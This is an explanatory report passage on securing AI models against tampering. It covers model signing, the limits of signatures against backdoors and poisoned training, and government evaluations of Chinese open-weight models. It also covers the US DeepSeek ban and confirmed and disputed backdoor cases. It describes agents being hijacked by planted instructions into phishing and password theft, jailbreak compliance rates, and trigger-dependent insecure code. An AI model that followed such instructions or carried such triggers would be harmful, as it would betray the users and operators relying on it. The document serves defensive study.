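4. The buyer checks the signature on the manifest, calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

NVIDIA explains that one signature covers the whole manifest, so the buyer verifies all the files as a unit. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

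The buyer still has to know whose signature to expect. Developers can sign with long-lasting keys, but they then have to keep those keys secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead ties a signature to an online account, using a key that lasts only minutes, and records the signature in a public log. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the example command for checking a model includes the identity that the buyer expects. The buyer needs to check that identity because an attacker who uploads a backdoored copy of a popular model under a similar name can also sign it, producing a valid signature for the attacker's own account.

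### What a signature is worth

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular person or company signed them. This protects against doctored copies of a respected model and edits to stored weights, two of the routes that Reese and colleagues describe. It does not protect against a developer who trained on poisoned data or planted a backdoor. In the *BadNets* scenario, the dishonest trainer could sign the street-sign classifier before delivering it.

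Developers often convert a finished model into another format so that it will run on different systems. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites cases in which tampered conversion software added hidden branches to clean models. If the developer signed the file after such a conversion, the signature would cover the hidden branches too.

But signatures can strengthen other checks. Several of the best detection methods compare a fine-tuned model with its public original, and they are unreliable if somebody has tampered with the original. The buyer can check the developer's signature on the original to rule out tampering after release and confirm exactly which model they are using as a reference.

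Model signing is recent. OpenSSF released the first full version of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025), and a specification followed in June. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, had both built in signing by July. NVIDIA signs every model version in its catalogue. In September the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, set out levels of adoption in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), with tamper-proof records about a model as the long-term aim.

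Nobody appears to have published how many of the models people download in 2026 are signed, or how many buyers check the signatures. The second number is probably more important, because a signature protects buyers only if someone checks it.

The standard also allows for signed information about a model's version and training. A false statement there would carry the supplier's signature, which could help in a dispute, but proving what a model learned from is a separate and much harder problem. Checking a model's files also doesn't cover the hardware that runs them. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) split a backdoor between a slightly altered model and a trojan in the chip running it, and leading model-level defences missed it.

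### Government tests of Chinese models

A signature is least useful when the buyer distrusts the developer. Western governments are in this position with Chinese open-weight models, which are among the most capable that anyone can download. In the United States, a centre within NIST is responsible for evaluating them. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it has since changed its name again, and its duties include assessing "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' systems.

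Its published evaluations have mostly concerned other risks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The main security findings were:

- **Hijacking.** In these tests, an AI agent comes across malicious instructions while doing a task for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
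- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting round a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

These weaknesses are real, but none is evidence of tampering. A model can be easy to hijack simply because its developer did little to prevent it.

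Later results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. However, it never refused to help in ten tests of developing software exploits. The hijacking results suggest that any weakness to such attacks belongs to particular models rather than to Chinese models in general.

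That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability and safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

Neither of the July reports lists a search for hidden triggers, and the published DeepSeek findings do not include one. CAISI could have tried, at least on GLM-5.2, because it had downloaded the complete weights. But these models are far larger than any on which researchers have tested a backdoor scanner. The evaluations measure how capable a model is and how easily outsiders can misuse it, but they can't rule out a backdoor planted by its supplier.

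Evaluation is also becoming part of federal purchasing. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. The agreement is meant to support evaluations when the government acquires models for USAi, its shared AI platform.

### The DeepSeek ban

In late July 2026, without waiting for a test that could find backdoors, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order became public on October 19. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The official notice alleges "multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access company systems and sensitive American data.

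The order probably rests on a federal supply-chain security law that, according to the National Law Review, set up a council to assess suppliers with help from the intelligence agencies. The council can recommend that officials remove a product from government systems or exclude a supplier from contracts. DHS procurement rules forbid contractors to violate such orders, in the same part that bans TikTok from government and contractor systems. Because the council assesses the supplier, officials do not have to show that anyone has tampered with a particular product. Accreditation of foundries also judges the supplier, but it approves suppliers rather than excluding them.

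The ban does not apply to private computers or personal use. Enforcing it will be difficult. Udinmwen (2026) says in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party products are a major challenge to track. A software company may have fine-tuned a DeepSeek model and sold the result under its own name. Signed records of which model came from which would help, but only if every company in the chain kept them honestly.

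China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security. In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Zhang (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and threatened to respond if it did real harm.

### Using a distrusted model or refusing it

People who favour using Chinese models usually start with what the models offer. CAISI itself estimated that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, demand had outgrown the company's computers and it stopped taking subscriptions. Once the weights are public, other organisations can run and modify the model without Moonshot. The experts in Zhang's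 article argue that restrictions would raise American companies' costs and hurt innovation without stopping the models' spread elsewhere. They were speaking to Chinese state media, but American companies had their own reasons to worry. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley in July over possible bans, as Chinese models gained users abroad.

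The cost argument is weaker than it looks. A model that is free to download still needs expensive computers to run. In the 2025 evaluation, one American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance for 35% less.

People who would refuse Chinese models think depending on them is itself dangerous. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said of the DeepSeek results that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), a supporter of this view says the evaluation confirms old warnings that Chinese models "are easier to subvert". On this view, a buyer shouldn't have to find a backdoor before refusing a model, because the Chinese government could pressure its developer at any time.

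Some of these dangers have practical remedies. A buyer who runs the weights on their own computers sends no data to servers in China. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way, without contacting Z.ai's service. A buyer can also restrict what an agent may do, which limits the damage from hijacking. Reese and colleagues recommend combining measures such as provenance checks, input and output filters, and continuous monitoring. For critical systems, they also want a dedicated team or certification body to attack each model before deployment.

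These measures protect less well against a backdoor, and how well depends on what the model is used for. An isolated computer can prevent a model from sending secrets out, but the model can still write code with a subtle security hole, and the buyer may then copy that code into a product. For work like this, people or another supplier's model have to check the output.

Refusing a supplier also has drawbacks. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones, but the leading American models are closed. A buyer who switches to one trusts the supplier more but can no longer inspect the weights.

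American open-weight models avoid this trade-off, and some are popular. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's gpt-oss had in its first month. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. But like the military's accredited foundries, a trusted supplier of open weights may not have the best product. American developers also don't know everything in their training data, so a domestic model could still contain a backdoor that an outsider planted through a website.

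### The record of real attacks

Public evidence of real hardware trojans is thin, and the best-known cases are disputed. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Amazon and Apple. All three companies denied it, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its report, but nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. The reported attack also involved an extra chip on a board, not a hidden change inside a chip.

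Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods had stronger physical evidence in 2012. They extracted a secret key from the ProASIC3, a configurable chip with military uses, and showed that it unlocked undocumented functions, which they called a backdoor. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass users' security and that the key was for a factory test facility. The purpose of the hidden access is disputed, but nothing suggests that a foundry added it without the designer's knowledge.

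For AI models, the confirmed attacks have involved code. Childress and colleagues list a hijacked component in test versions of PyTorch, a popular AI programming library, in December 2022, and models containing malware on Hugging Face in February 2024.

They also report on Guardian, a commercial scanner that examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face in six months. It flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Some were suspected backdoors in the architecture, including one in a public model that plays simulated football. No public analysis has shown that any of these suspected backdoors can be triggered, so Childress and colleagues do not treat them as confirmed attacks. A real architectural backdoor would be serious because it can survive retraining. In one experiment that Childress and colleagues cite, such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers had reset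 all the weights and retrained the model on clean data.

No public evidence shows that a supplier has deliberately hidden a harmful backdoor in the weights of a released model. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers and disclosed them. Some Chinese models behave differently depending on the language or topic, which can look like a backdoor. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Unlike a hidden backdoor, this difference is visible to anyone who asks the same question in two of those languages, one of them Chinese.

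The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security holes 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of the model's political training than a deliberate plan. The weights alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record why the developer trained the model as it did.

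The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A backdoor that nobody has triggered does no visible damage, and a government that found one might keep quiet about it. The GAO's full report on trusted chips, for example, was for official use only, and Mak's public testimony left out the details the Defense Department considered sensitive.
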